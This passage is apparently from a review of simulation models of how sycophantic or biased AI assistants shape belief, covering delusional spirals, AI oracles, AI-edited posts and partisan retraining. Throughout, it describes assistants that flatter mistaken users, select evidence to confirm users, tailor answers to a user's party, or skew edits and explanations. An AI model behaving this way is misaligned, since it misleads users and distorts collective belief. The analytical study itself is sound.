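User satisfaction is a plausible channel for such a loop. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an impartial chatbot agrees 60 per cent of the time with a user who is convinced of the truth, and 40 per cent of the time with a user who is convinced of the falsehood. If people approve of replies that agree with them, full sycophancy would raise the approval rate by 40 percentage points for the first user and 60 for the second. A chatbot that adjusts to approval would therefore gain the most approval by flattering people who are wrong. If the adjustment raises π above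 1/6, a false belief that the user would otherwise have abandoned can become permanent.

Ghosh and colleagues keep the strength of the feedback constant and add something that Chandra and colleagues leave out, a tendency for convictions to fade. Their variable L is the log-odds of the false belief. Without a chatbot, a person moves from the true view to the false one at rate r₁ and back at rate r₂, and so settles at a probability of r₁/(r₁ + r₂) for the false view. The chatbot adds a push proportional to the person's current conviction:

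rate of change of L = aL + r₁(1 + e^(−L)) − r₂(1 + e^L)

The feedback strength a is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery, so the loop has no effect if either is zero.

When the two rates are equal, the outcome changes at a threshold of a = r₁ + r₂. Below it, every user returns to even odds however the conversation began. Above it, even odds become unstable and two stable convictions appear, one on each side, and a slight initial tilt decides which one the user reaches. Ghosh and colleagues picture this as a ball rolling downhill. Weak feedback gives a single valley at even odds, and strong feedback gives a valley on either side of a hill. Stronger feedback deepens both valleys.

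People remain uncertain even when feedback exceeds the threshold. With feedback 10 per cent above it, the two groups settle at probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32. At twice the threshold, they settle at 0.90 and 0.10, and holding people at 99 per cent would require feedback nearly 11 times the threshold. In Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, confidence can keep rising towards certainty because a user never forgets a reply. A survey that counted only people who were 99 per cent sure would find a spiral in that model but would miss even a complete split in the population that Ghosh and colleagues describe.

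If people lean one way by temperament, so that r₁ and r₂ differ, the landscape tilts. It can then have two valleys only if a² exceeds 4r₁r₂, and even then a strong tilt can erase the shallower one.

The "stochastic" part of the model is a stream of outside evidence with an average strength and a random component. Reliable evidence tilts the landscape towards the true view and, if it is strong enough, removes the false valley. The random component occasionally pushes a person over the hill. Given enough time, users can change sides in either direction, and the long-run share holding each view does not depend on where people began. The time this takes increases exponentially with the height of the hill. In one illustration, Ghosh and colleagues follow 50 users who start near even odds, leaning slightly towards the false view, and the group separates into people who end up deluded and people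 who don't.

Ghosh and colleagues agree with Chandra and colleagues that true statements are not a sufficient safeguard. In their model, a factual sycophant selects evidence in proportion to what the user already believes, which is equivalent to increasing a. They also find that this chatbot is harder to counter than one that makes things up, but this result comes largely from the model's assumption that the fabricating chatbot draws on evidence that favours the truth on average, whatever the user thinks. Informed users are also safe by definition, because the model represents awareness of sycophancy as a near-zero liking for flattery. All the parameter values are illustrative, and the model has no time unit, so it cannot show whether a user reaches a valley in a day or a year.

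### From separate users to a society

In these models, people who start undecided can split into two confident groups without any contact, so homophily and hostility between groups play no part. Every user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation is identical at the start, and at π = 0.8 about 44 per cent become sure of the false answer while nearly all the rest become sure of the true one. Which answer a user becomes sure of depends on the first few opinions and replies, which are partly a matter of luck.

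Using one user's risk to predict how a society will divide assumes, however, that users' outcomes are independent. Millions of people use the same few assistants. If an assistant tends to invent the same supporting study for everyone who asks, or mentions the same true headline first, users who start undecided will tend to reach the same conclusion. The probability of delusion for one user might still be 44 per cent, but the population would sometimes be mostly right and sometimes mostly wrong. A simulation that draws fresh evidence for every user cannot produce that outcome, and averaging the results over many runs hides it.

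A split also requires people to disagree about the same thing. The 19 users whose logs are analyzed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had often developed their own pseudoscientific theories or come to believe that the chatbot was sentient. Many people with private convictions are a different social problem from two camps, and the two can't be told apart by the share of users who end up deluded.

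Adding news to Chandra and colleagues' model quickly weakens the spiral. Suppose that between conversations with the chatbot, the user receives m pieces of independent evidence per reply, each as reliable as an impartial reply, and takes them at face value. A false belief can then sustain itself only if the level of sycophancy, π, is above (1 + m)/6. One piece of news per reply doubles the threshold from 1/6 to 1/3, and with five, no level of sycophancy is enough. The calculation doesn't account for people choosing their news and discounting what they dislike. Such biased assimilation would lower the threshold again.

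How quickly conviction fades matters just as much. In the worst case, with π = 1, every reply adds 0.405 to the log-odds of a user who always voices the same view. If her log-odds also shrink by a fixed fraction each round, they eventually level off, and a loss of 9 per cent per round is enough to keep her confidence below 99 per cent permanently. The number of catastrophic spirals would then fall to zero, but most of the harm would remain because she would still end up more than 98 per cent sure. Evidence from real conversations supports some fading. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) finds that a model in which the chatbot has a decaying influence on the user fits chat logs better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot.

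Friends would counteract a split among separate users, as the peer pull does in the minimal model, but they can also pick up the error. Konigsberg adds a second stage to Chandra and colleagues' model, in which each user, after 50 rounds with the chatbot, has a ten-round conversation with someone who has never used it. The user reports honestly, but from beliefs the chatbot has distorted. When the chatbot is fully sycophantic, the listener's average belief in the truth is 11.4 percentage points lower than when it is impartial. If the chatbot can only make true statements, the loss is 1.6 points. Warned users almost never become deluded, but their listeners still lose 9.8 points.

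Konigsberg attributes this last result to tone, arguing that a warned user's moderate, hedged opinions do not put the listener on guard. But the simulated listener is never on guard, since she treats every speaker as an honest informant. Simple averaging explains the result better. Under full sycophancy, half of the unwarned users are certain of the truth and half are certain of the falsehood, while the warned users stay undecided. The average belief is about one half in both groups, so both leave their listeners at about one half on average, whereas a speaker certain of the truth would have brought them to about 0.65. The warned users mostly pass on their lack of knowledge. The unwarned users mislead some of their listeners and inform others, which the difference in averages does not show.

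Real friends influence each other, and over longer periods, but Ghosh and colleagues leave peer influence to future extensions of their model. Leaving it out is perhaps reasonable for the most serious cases. Eugene Torres, the accountant whose story opens both Chandra and colleagues' paper and Konigsberg's, came to believe within weeks of using a chatbot that the universe was false, and cut ties with his family on its advice. A model without friends fits him better than it fits most users, who keep talking to other people.

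## Simulations in which users also influence one another

Most people who discuss their beliefs with an assistant also discuss them with other people, and a few models simulate both. In the three models below, people influence each other in much the same way, by averaging their opinions. The AI reports the population's average opinion in one model, reinforces the view each user already holds in another, and edits what people write to one another in the third. Only the AI that reinforces each user's view is sycophantic in the strict sense. The other two models help show which features of an AI push a population's opinions together and which push them apart or to one side.

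### An oracle that reports the average

Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, starts from the Hegselmann-Krause rule, with its confidence distance ε. The oracle is an AI that answers questions by pooling what people believe and has no other access to the facts. The question has a true numerical answer, such as the number of named mammal species. In each step, a person's opinion becomes

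xᵢ(t+1) = βO(t) + (1 − β)[ατ + (1 − α) × average of opinions within ε of xᵢ(t)]

O is the oracle's report, β is the weight a person gives it, τ is the truth, and α is the weight a person gives their own evidence about the truth. The simulation has 500 people, whose starting opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and τ is 0.8.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Confidence distance ε | 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 |
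| Weight on the oracle β, for people who use it | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 |
| Weight on the truth α, for people with access to it | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 |
| Chance that a person has access to the oracle | 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 1 |
| Chance that a person has access to the truth | 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 1 |
| When people use the oracle | always, or only if its report is within ε of their own opinion |

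When nobody has access to the truth and everybody always uses the oracle, all opinions converge to 0.5, the average of the starting opinions, at every weight Rodrigo tried, including 0.01. Everybody receives the same number from the oracle, and each person's opinion moves a fraction β of the way towards it. The rest of the update is an average of existing opinions, which cannot widen the range, so the distance between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks by at least a fraction β in every step. At β = 0.01, it falls from 1 to below 0.01 within 459 steps. Clusters further apart than ε would never influence each other again without the oracle, but at this weight the oracle closes the gaps between them by 1 per cent a step until they come within range and merge. In the terms of the minimal model, the oracle adds a peer pull of β that acts regardless of bounded confidence.

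This argument requires only that everyone receive the same report and give it the same weight, whatever the oracle reports. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe another extension of the Hegselmann-Krause rule, by Li and co-authors, in which the AI systems hold fixed opinions. If everyone always heeded one such AI, they would all come to share its opinion, however odd. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, an AI that feeds a weighted average of people's beliefs back to them also produces a consensus, which can be further from the average of their original information than the consensus they would have reached without it.

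The outcome changes when people use the oracle only if its report is close to what they already think. With ε = 0.08 and the oracle at 0.5, only people between 0.42 and 0.58 use it, so it has no effect on a cluster at 0.2. In the simulations, opinions then generally settle into several clusters, as they do without an oracle. However, when ε is large and the oracle's weight is small, some runs end in a single cluster. Rodrigo suggests that a weak oracle moves people slowly enough for the groups near the middle to pick up others on the way. It is hard to say how often this happens, because each combination of settings was run only five times. An outcome with a one in five chance would be missing from about a third of such sets of five.

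Selective use is the closest this model comes to belief validation, since people accept the AI's reply only when it roughly confirms their view. But the reply is still the population average, so anyone who accepts it moves towards the middle. A belief-validating assistant would instead adapt the reply to the person. If a share s of each reply reflects the user's own opinion, the rest reflects the population average, and everyone always uses the assistant, the gap between settled clusters shrinks by a fraction β(1 − s) per step. With β = 0.01, the gap halves every 69 steps at s = 0 and about every 690 steps at s = 0.9. The clusters last only at s = 1, so replies that merely lean towards the user delay agreement in this model but do not prevent it.

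Rodrigo defines polarization as the standard deviation of opinions, so a population that agrees on 0.5 has zero polarization even though everyone in it is wrong by 0.3. A separate measure, the average distance from the truth, captures this error.

### How the oracle delays the truth

If everybody has some access to the truth, everybody eventually reaches it, with or without an oracle. Rodrigo expected the oracle to speed this up, but it often slowed people down, most of all when they gave the oracle a lot of weight and the truth very little. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.32, people first gathered quickly around the oracle's report and then moved slowly together towards the truth at 0.8. The oracle drew those who had started close to 0.8 away from a nearly correct opinion, which left them less accurate for a long time.

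Once everyone agrees, the oracle reports what people already think, so giving it weight reduces the weight they give the evidence. In each step, people close a fraction (1 − β)α of their distance from the truth instead of α. With the values above, the distance halves every 102 steps instead of every 69. In Rodrigo's formula, the oracle's average is also one step out of date, which lengthens the halving time to about 134 steps.

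The oracle helps, however, when only some people can see the truth. Without it, a high α makes things worse for the community as a whole, because informed people move quickly to the truth, 0.8, and leave everyone else outside their confidence distance. Hegselmann and Krause found this in 2006. The oracle keeps the two groups connected. Suppose 5 per cent of people are at 0.8 and the rest are at 0.5. The oracle reports the average, 0.515, the majority moves towards it, and this raises the next report. Opinions stop changing only when everybody is at 0.8. In one simulation, where 5 per cent of people had access to the truth and everyone used the oracle, the whole community reached 0.8.

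Rodrigo adds that this requires people to give the oracle enough weight. That requirement may come partly from the simulation's stopping rule, which ends a run when nobody's opinion changes by as much as 0.0001 in a step. At an oracle weight of 0.01, a majority that follows a 5 per cent minority moves by less than that once the gap between them falls below 0.2. The run would then stop and record a lasting disagreement, although the majority was still moving toward the minority.

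Restricting the oracle to the opinions of people with access to the truth did not markedly change how far people ended up from the truth. The oracle then converged on 0.8, but this does little to help people who use it only when it agrees with them.

### Private assistants and a few teachers

Ghosh and colleagues modelled a single user whose assistant reinforces their conviction. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), the same three researchers give every member of a network such an assistant and add influence between neighbours. As before, L is the log-odds of the false belief. For person i, the rate of change of L is the sum of these terms:

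- **aLᵢ + r₁(1 + e^(−Lᵢ)) − r₂(1 + e^(Lᵢ))**, the assistant's feedback and the person's own drift, both unchanged from the single-user model.
- **−kμ**, a steady push towards the truth from the sources the assistant cites, where μ is their average reliability and k is how much attention the person pays to them.
- **J(Lⱼ − Lᵢ)**, summed over the person's ordinary neighbours, which pulls the person towards each of them with strength J.
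- **J(T − Lᵢ)**, summed over any neighbours who are "teachers", whose shared log-odds is T.
- **Random noise**, which stands for the uneven quality of the evidence.

Teachers are a small minority in the best-connected positions. They ignore their neighbours and become steadily more convinced of the truth. Their belief at time t is T = T₀ − vt, where T₀ is their starting belief and v is how fast they learn.

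The main simulations use 1,000 people on a network that grows one person at a time. Each newcomer forms three ties, preferably with people who already have many, which produces a few highly connected hubs. By the paper's formula for networks of this type, the best-connected 5 per cent of people account for about 22 per cent of all ties. The simulated population stays on the false side without teachers, but its average belief eventually crosses to the true side when they are included.

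Ordinary neighbours alone don't help, because their term depends on differences between people's beliefs. Once everyone holds the same false belief, these differences are zero, and each person is influenced only by their own assistant. A teacher's pull does not vanish in this way, because T keeps changing regardless of what the neighbours believe.

### The tipping time

To calculate how long a rescue takes, *Teacher Knows It Best* replaces every ordinary person with the population average. The false belief is then a valley in a landscape, and the teachers gradually tilt the landscape until the valley disappears. Let w be the teachers' pull on an average person, which is J times the average number of ties times the share of ties that teachers hold. The key quantity is

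C = (a − w) / (2√(r₁r₂))

The valley disappears when the average belief is at

m = arccosh C − ½ ln(r₂/r₁)

which happens at time

t = {2√(r₁r₂)[Cm − √(C² − 1)] − kμ − (r₂ − r₁)}/(wv) + T₀/v

None of this applies unless C is at least 1, since otherwise there is no separate valley to escape from.

In simulations, the formula worked better on larger networks, and it held for networks with hubs and networks with random ties. It failed when J was very small and on small-world networks, in which a person's contacts tend to know each other. The small-world failure is a serious limit because real social networks have this property. In the Twitter and Facebook samples that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, more than half of the possible ties among an average user's contacts exist.

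The default parameters do not fit the theory either. The caption of the paper's first figure lists a = 1.0, r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.4, which give C = 0.88 before subtracting the teachers' pull and a lower value after. Ghosh and colleagues state the same condition in their single-user paper, where two stable beliefs require a² to exceed 4r₁r₂. The default parameters do not meet it, since a² is 1 and 4r₁r₂ is 1.28.

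Solving the equation with these defaults, including k = 1 and μ = 0.5, gives a single resting point, so the population isn't trapped. Everyone ends up about 77 per cent sure of the false view, whatever they believed at the start. Without an assistant they would still settle at 67 per cent, because the chosen rates make people twice as ready to drift towards the falsehood as away from it. As the teachers become surer of the truth, the resting point falls gradually, with no sudden tipping. If the teachers are the best-connected 5 per cent, it falls below 50 per cent once they are about 90 per cent sure. The comparisons of simulated and predicted tipping times must therefore have used other values, but their captions don't list a, r₁ or r₂.

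### Few fast teachers or many slow ones

*Teacher Knows It Best* also examines how to spend a limited budget, defined as the teachers' share of ties multiplied by their speed v. It finds that a few very well-connected teachers who learn fast are better than a larger number who learn slowly. The proof takes the derivative of the tipping time with respect to the teachers' share of ties, holding the budget fixed. This derivative is proportional to T₀ − m, so more teachers are worse if T₀ is above m and better if it is below.

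This happens because the teachers' total pull at the tipping point is proportional to their share of ties times (m − T₀ + vt), which equals the share times (m − T₀) plus the budget times t. The budget term does not depend on how the money is divided. The other term gives an advantage to teachers who begin closer to the truth than m and a disadvantage to those who begin further away. Adding teachers increases either effect.

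The table applies the formula to a case that does have a tipping point, with *a* increased to 2 and the other defaults unchanged. The budget is the same in both columns. By the paper's formula, the best-connected 1.25 per cent have half as many ties in total as the best-connected 5 per cent.

| Teachers' starting log-odds T₀ | Tipping time, 5% of people with v = 0.2 | Tipping time, 1.25% of people with v = 0.4 |
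|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (38% sure of the false view) | 38 | 43 |
| 0.5 (62% sure) | 43 | 45 |
| 2.0 (88% sure) | 51 | 49 |

The few fast teachers win only if they start out more than about 81 per cent sure of the falsehood. In the paper's text, teachers begin on the false side, "equally unaware of the reality" as everyone else, but the figure caption lists a starting belief of −0.5, which is on the true side. With the listed r₁ and r₂, m can never fall below 0.35, so a start of −0.5 always reverses the budget result. The middle row shows that starting on the false side isn't enough to restore it.

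The result holds for teachers recruited from a population that has already settled into the false belief, because such a population is always beyond m. The strategy is wrong when the topic is new and the teachers start out undecided. Because m depends on the density of the network, the strength of conformity and the height of the barrier, the paper's conclusion that the strategy depends on none of these is too strong.

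The result also depends on how the budget is defined. If the budget limited the number of teachers times their speed, rather than their share of ties times their speed, 1.25 per cent of people could move at v = 0.8. In the table's first row, they would tip the population after 21 units of time, compared with 38 for the larger group. Hubs have an advantage because each has many ties, and a budget that counts ties removes it.

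A more basic difficulty is that teachers become more persuasive the more certain they are, without limit. In the first row, when the population tips, the larger group is at log-odds of about −8, or 99.97 per cent sure of the truth. The smaller group is at about −18, which means it sees one chance in tens of millions that it is wrong. In the model, people respond more than twice as strongly to the smaller group, although nobody in a conversation could tell the two levels of certainty apart. Under bounded confidence, deluded people would have stopped listening to both groups long before the population tipped.

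### Agreement and error have different causes

The oracle model and the teacher model differ in two assumptions, which have separate effects. One is whether everyone gets the same reply. Rodrigo's oracle gives everyone the same number, which draws their views together. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, each person's assistant reflects their own conviction, so the assistants do nothing to reduce disagreement. If a is large enough compared with J, the assistants can increase disagreement, and a model that tracks only the population average would not show the resulting camps.

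The models also differ in how a person responds to hearing their own view repeated. Rodrigo's rule only averages, so the person's belief doesn't change. The teacher model adds the feedback aL to the existing belief, as though the repetition were fresh evidence. This directional updating is what keeps the population wrong. If an oracle that repeated the average conviction replaced every private assistant in the teacher model, and people also treated its reports as fresh evidence, they would agree more closely but be just as deluded on average.

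Rodrigo's model and the teacher model also differ in how the truth affects beliefs. In Rodrigo's model, informed people close a fixed fraction of their distance from the truth in every step, so the pull is strongest on those who are most wrong. The corresponding term in the teacher model, kμ, is the same size whatever a person believes, while the assistant's feedback grows with conviction. Without teachers, kμ would have to rise from 0.5 to about 1.8 to remove the false valley in the example with a = 2. A pull proportional to the distance from the truth would instead offset part of a, and any such pull above about 0.87 would leave the population with a single resting point.

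Neither model addresses the empirical question of whether real evidence works like a constant nudge or like a pull that strengthens with error. People who are badly wrong about something they can check, such as the price of a house they are trying to sell, get strong corrections, while people with mistaken theories of physics may get almost none.

### An AI that edits what people write

An AI can also influence a population without talking to anyone about their beliefs. In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI rewrites people's posts before others read them. People follow Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with λ as the weight on their original opinion, but respond to the edited posts:

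xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

The weight Wᵢⱼ is how much user i is influenced by user j, and f is the change the AI makes. Opinions range from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On each topic, f is biased in a fixed direction rather than towards the user's opinion, so this is not a model of sycophancy.

A small bias grows because each round of edits starts from opinions that earlier edits have already moved. Suppose that the average opinion is 0.4, that λ is 0.3 for everyone, and that the AI moves each post a fifth of the way towards 0.9. The first round of editing raises the average post from 0.4 to 0.5. People give the edited posts a weight of 0.7 and their initial opinions a weight of 0.3, so their average opinion moves to 0.47. In the next round, the AI raises the average post from 0.47 to 0.56, and the average opinion moves to 0.51. It eventually settles at 0.56, which is mildly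 in favour rather than mildly against. The total increase is 0.16, compared with 0.10 from a single edit.

To make the edits realistic, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated them from Twitter posts that language models had improved, using automatic classifiers to score each post before and after. Some edits reversed a post's meaning. When Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved posts against feminism, 61 per cent of the results were scored as in favour, while fewer than 1 per cent of posts in favour flipped the other way. For the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19 per cent and 1 per cent. Some of these flips may be scoring errors, since the classifiers judged only 82 per cent of human posts on feminism correctly. The main analysis leaves out flipped posts, on the reasoning that few people would publish a post that contradicts their views, and measures the smaller shifts in the rest.

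The simulations apply Gemma's estimated edits to a sample of the real Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower ties. A fixed share of users always let the AI edit their posts, and the rest never do. In the main example, on abortion, 40 per cent of users start in favour and the rest against. λ averages 0.3, and each simulation in this example runs for 100 steps and is repeated 20 times. Without AI, average opinion stays against, but it becomes more favourable as more people use the AI. Across topics, opinion shifts further in the direction of the AI's bias when the edits are more strongly biased. The shift is largest when opinion is nearly balanced and the AI favours the smaller side.

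Tsirtsis and colleagues report that the final shift is up to 8.9 times the bias of a single edit. This ratio can be large even when the single edit hardly changes anything. In the simple case, where everyone has the same λ and influence is balanced, their formula keeps the ratio below (1 − λ)/λ. That limit is 2.3 at λ = 0.3, and a ratio of 8.9 would need λ to be about 0.1 or lower. The simulated network isn't balanced, so the limit may not hold there. Still, the size of the effect clearly depends on how easily people abandon their original views, which the simulations assume rather than measure.

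On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some users' opinions kept changing indefinitely while the population average stayed still. In a variant of the model, the average moved further in the AI's direction even though people used the AI less as their opinions became stronger.

### Unequal support and stronger wording

One part of the same study comes closer to validation. X (formerly Twitter) has a button that asks the Grok chatbot to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature with X's published instructions and applied it to 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against, which produced 1,170 one-sentence claims. For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For posts against, most claims supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. These differences in support and opposition came largely from an instruction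 to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When the researchers removed it, neither difference was statistically significant.

If an assistant supports both sides but favours one, its net push is larger on that side. In the minimal model, a population that starts perfectly balanced would then drift towards that side. Measuring only how often the assistant agrees with users overall would not reveal this.

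Editing can also strengthen what a person wrote. In examples from Tsirtsis and colleagues, a feminist post's score rises from 0.70 to 0.97 after a Llama model improves it, and a light-hearted post about possibly becoming a vicar falls from 0.23 to 0.06 on the atheism scale after Gemma improves it. The examples were chosen to illustrate bias in one direction on each topic, so they don't establish how often an AI strengthens both sides of the same argument. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that general strengthening doesn't occur.

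Without that assumption, the whole population can drift towards one extreme. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, the AI multiplies the strength of every post by k, and everyone reads a fair sample of all posts. The average opinion then moves towards an extreme if (1 − λ)k is above 1, which at λ = 0.3 means a k above 1.43. The spread of opinions falls to λ times its original value because everyone reads the same mix. A private assistant that exaggerates in the same way can instead create two camps, because it strengthens each user's own view rather than the population's.

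If two equal groups get only a tenth of their reading from each other and k is above 1.79, the gap between their averages grows, limited only by the ends of the scale. If k is between 1.43 and 1.79, the gap stays bounded and both groups drift towards the same extreme, unless their averages cancel out exactly.

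## Simulations in which assistants learn from their users

Most of the simulated assistants described so far follow a fixed rule, but developers retrain real assistants on conversations and on users' ratings of replies. People whose opinions an assistant has already influenced therefore help shape its next version. Whether this loop divides or unites a population depends largely on which users' feedback trains which assistant.

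### Two groups, one assistant or two

A small extension of the minimal model shows why. It is again an original illustration with arbitrary numbers. Two groups of equal size start with average opinions of −0.3 and 0.5 and have no contact with each other. Users give the best ratings to replies 1.2 times as strong as their own view, so in each round the developer sets the assistant's position at 1.2 times the average opinion of its users. People then move a tenth of the way towards that position. The table compares one assistant trained on both groups with a separate assistant for each group.

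| Arrangement | Group averages | Gap between groups | Shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.30 and 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One shared assistant, 20 rounds | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| One assistant each, 20 rounds | −0.45 and 0.74 | 1.19 | 0.15 |

The population average moves by the same amount whether people share one assistant or use separate ones. The shared assistant gives everyone the same reply, which closes a tenth of the gap in each round, and the merged population then drifts towards the positive extreme. With separate assistants, the gap grows by 2 per cent a round.

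Real users don't sort themselves so neatly. Suppose that in each round a share s of each group, chosen afresh, uses the group's own assistant and the rest use the other one. The gap is then multiplied in each round by

1 + b[k(2s − 1)² − 1]

where b is the fraction people move (0.1) and k is the strength of the replies they prefer (1.2). The factor 2s − 1 is squared because people who cross over have two effects. Their ratings pull the other group's assistant towards their own side, and they hear a view from outside their group. If 10 per cent of each group cross over, the gap shrinks by 2.3 per cent a round instead of growing. The groups move apart only if about 96 per cent of each stay with their own assistant. If people prefer replies 1.6 times as strong as their own view, 90 per cent is enough.

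The speed of retraining matters because developers also limit how far training can move a model from a standard version. Modellers represent this limit, called regularization, as a pull toward a baseline. Suppose that users prefer an assistant whose position is k times their average opinion. Each update moves the assistant a fraction η of the way to that position and removes a fraction λ of its distance from neutral. The assistant then settles at about kη/(η + λ) times its users' average opinion. With k = 1.2 and λ = 0.01, an assistant with η = 0.1 settles at 1.09 times that opinion and drives two fully sorted groups apart. One with η = 0.02 settles at 0.8 times that opinion and brings the groups together near neutral, even though users' preferences are the same.

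### Political sorting among competing assistants

In the example, the modeller decides who uses which assistant. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, let users choose. Their simulation has 5,000 users and four assistants, all with positions between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half of the users are scattered around −0.4 and half around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The assistants start close to neutral, with small random differences. Each of the 100 steps has three parts:

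1. **Choice.** A user at x picks an assistant at z with a probability proportional to exp(−α|x − z|). The larger α is, the more political fit matters. In some runs, users also have a habit of returning to the assistant they used last.
2. **Feedback.** Each user sends a signal equal to their own position plus random noise.
3. **Retraining.** Each assistant moves to z + η(f − z) − λz, where f is the average signal from the people who chose it.

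The benchmark values are α = 4, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, with no habit. Under these settings, an assistant that happens to start slightly to the right attracts slightly more right-wing users, learns from them, moves further right and attracts still more. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". Each assistant's final position depends on its random starting position, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two.

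The spiral requires each assistant to learn from its own audience. When the researchers let users choose as usual but shuffled the feedback among them before retraining, the differences between assistants largely disappeared. Training every assistant on the whole population's average feedback had a similar effect.

### Training language models on partisan feedback

The simulation assumes that an assistant moves towards the politics of the people who rate it. To test this on real language models, Törnberg and colleagues used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with records of how Democrats and Republicans answered. They selected the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most and had a model write eight candidate answers to each. Fifty synthetic users then gave feedback on each question. A synthetic Democrat preferred the answer with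 the most support among surveyed Democrats and rejected the one with the least, and a synthetic Republican did the same with Republican support.

The researchers then trained two copies of the same model by direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. One copy learned from an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other from one that was 90 per cent Republican. Afterwards, both copies answered 160 questions that were not used in training.

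Averaged over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 40.9 per cent of these questions, compared with 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that leaned more towards Democratic opinion. When the researchers removed a whole policy area, such as foreign policy, from training and tested the models on it, Qwen kept about two-thirds or more of the partisan difference. The other two models kept less, and the political direction of their differences was less consistent.

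The size of the effect depends heavily on how intensively the copies are trained. With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, they disagreed on only 3.1 per cent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 per cent for Mistral, which is five or six questions out of 160. Some disagreement is also noise, and the study has no pairs of copies trained on the same kind of audience to show how much. A smaller experiment gives a rough idea. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of an even smaller Qwen model, replacing more and more of each partisan audience with a sample of the whole population. Disagreement fell from 31.9 per cent with separate audiences to 16.9 per cent with half of the feedback pooled, and to 3.8 per cent when both copies learned from the same population.

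The synthetic users are also more partisan than the people in the surveys. If 55 per cent of Democrats choose one of two options, every synthetic Democrat prefers it. This has much the same effect as a k above 1 in the two-group example, since the assistant learns an exaggerated version of its audience's opinion. The researchers describe the 90 to 10 split and the strong training as a stress test, and they acknowledge that feedback preserving the disagreement within each party would be an important check.

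An assistant could also please both Democrats and Republicans without drifting, by telling each what they want to hear. In an exploratory experiment with one run per model, the researchers trained Mistral and Qwen on balanced feedback in which each example stated the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 per cent of test questions, while Qwen did so on only 3 to 4 per cent. Such sycophancy could keep users of both parties on one assistant, but they would still get different replies.

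### When the assistants drift apart

Törnberg and colleagues find the conditions for the spiral by running the simulation over a grid of values. While the differences between assistants are small, the equations also give the boundary directly. A user on the right prefers whichever assistant is further right, and a user on the left prefers whichever is further left. Each step therefore multiplies the differences between the assistants by about

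1 + η(αA − 1) − λ

where A is the users' average distance from neutral, about 0.41 in the benchmark population. The differences grow if α is above (1 + λ/η)/A, which is 2.9 at the benchmark values of η and λ. Raising λ to 0.05 lifts the boundary to 4.9, above the benchmark α, which fits the finding that stronger regularization suppresses the drift. Shuffling the feedback removes the αA term, so the differences shrink by 6 per cent a step.

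It is unclear whether real users are above the boundary. Törnberg and colleagues derive α from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems and then chose one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. Users could produce the same gap by caring a lot about small political differences between assistants or a little about large ones. The value of α therefore depends on an assumption about d, half the difference between a user's political distances from the two assistants. The table shows which combinations would make the assistants drift apart at the benchmark η and λ.

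| Observed gap in choice | Assumed d | α | Without habit | With habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | differences shrink | differences shrink |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | differences shrink | differences grow |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | differences shrink | differences grow |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | differences grow | differences grow |

Of the four cases, the benchmark is the most favourable to the spiral and the only one that produces it without habit. Habit matters because 71 per cent of participants returned to a system they had previously preferred. In the simulation, a habit of that strength makes the assistants' audiences about 1.6 times as sensitive to political differences and lowers the boundary to about 1.8. Törnberg and colleagues caution that people may also return because they like the system's politics or quality, so counting all repeat choices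 as habit may exaggerate habit's effect.

The other parameters are even less certain. To estimate η, the researchers divide the partisan difference between the two trained copies by 0.64, the distance between the average positions of the two audiences. This gives 0.017 to 0.019 for mild training and 0.038 to 0.070 for strong training, but the method treats a difference in survey support as a distance on the simulation's left-right scale. The researchers choose λ rather than estimating it, and a simulation step does not represent a fixed length of time. They also have not tested whether users notice and respond to the differences that partisan training creates, because participants in the companion experiment chose among existing commercial systems.

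Users' positions are fixed in this model, so it shows division only among assistants. Letting users respond to their assistants could even make them more moderate. With two assistants and the benchmark values, the assistants settle at about −0.26 and 0.26, because regularization keeps each of them closer to neutral than its audience. The two groups of users are centred on −0.4 and 0.4, so users who averaged their views with their assistant's would on the whole move towards neutral. That would reduce A, and once A fell below 0.3 the assistants would also drift back together.

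Separate assistants would still leave more disagreement than a single neutral one, which would pull both groups all the way to the centre. As with a single assistant, people would become more extreme only if they preferred exaggerated replies or treated agreement as new evidence.

### One assistant and the lock-in hypothesis

With a single assistant, the main concern is loss of diversity. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and an AI that learns from them can become permanently convinced of something false because they count the same evidence repeatedly.

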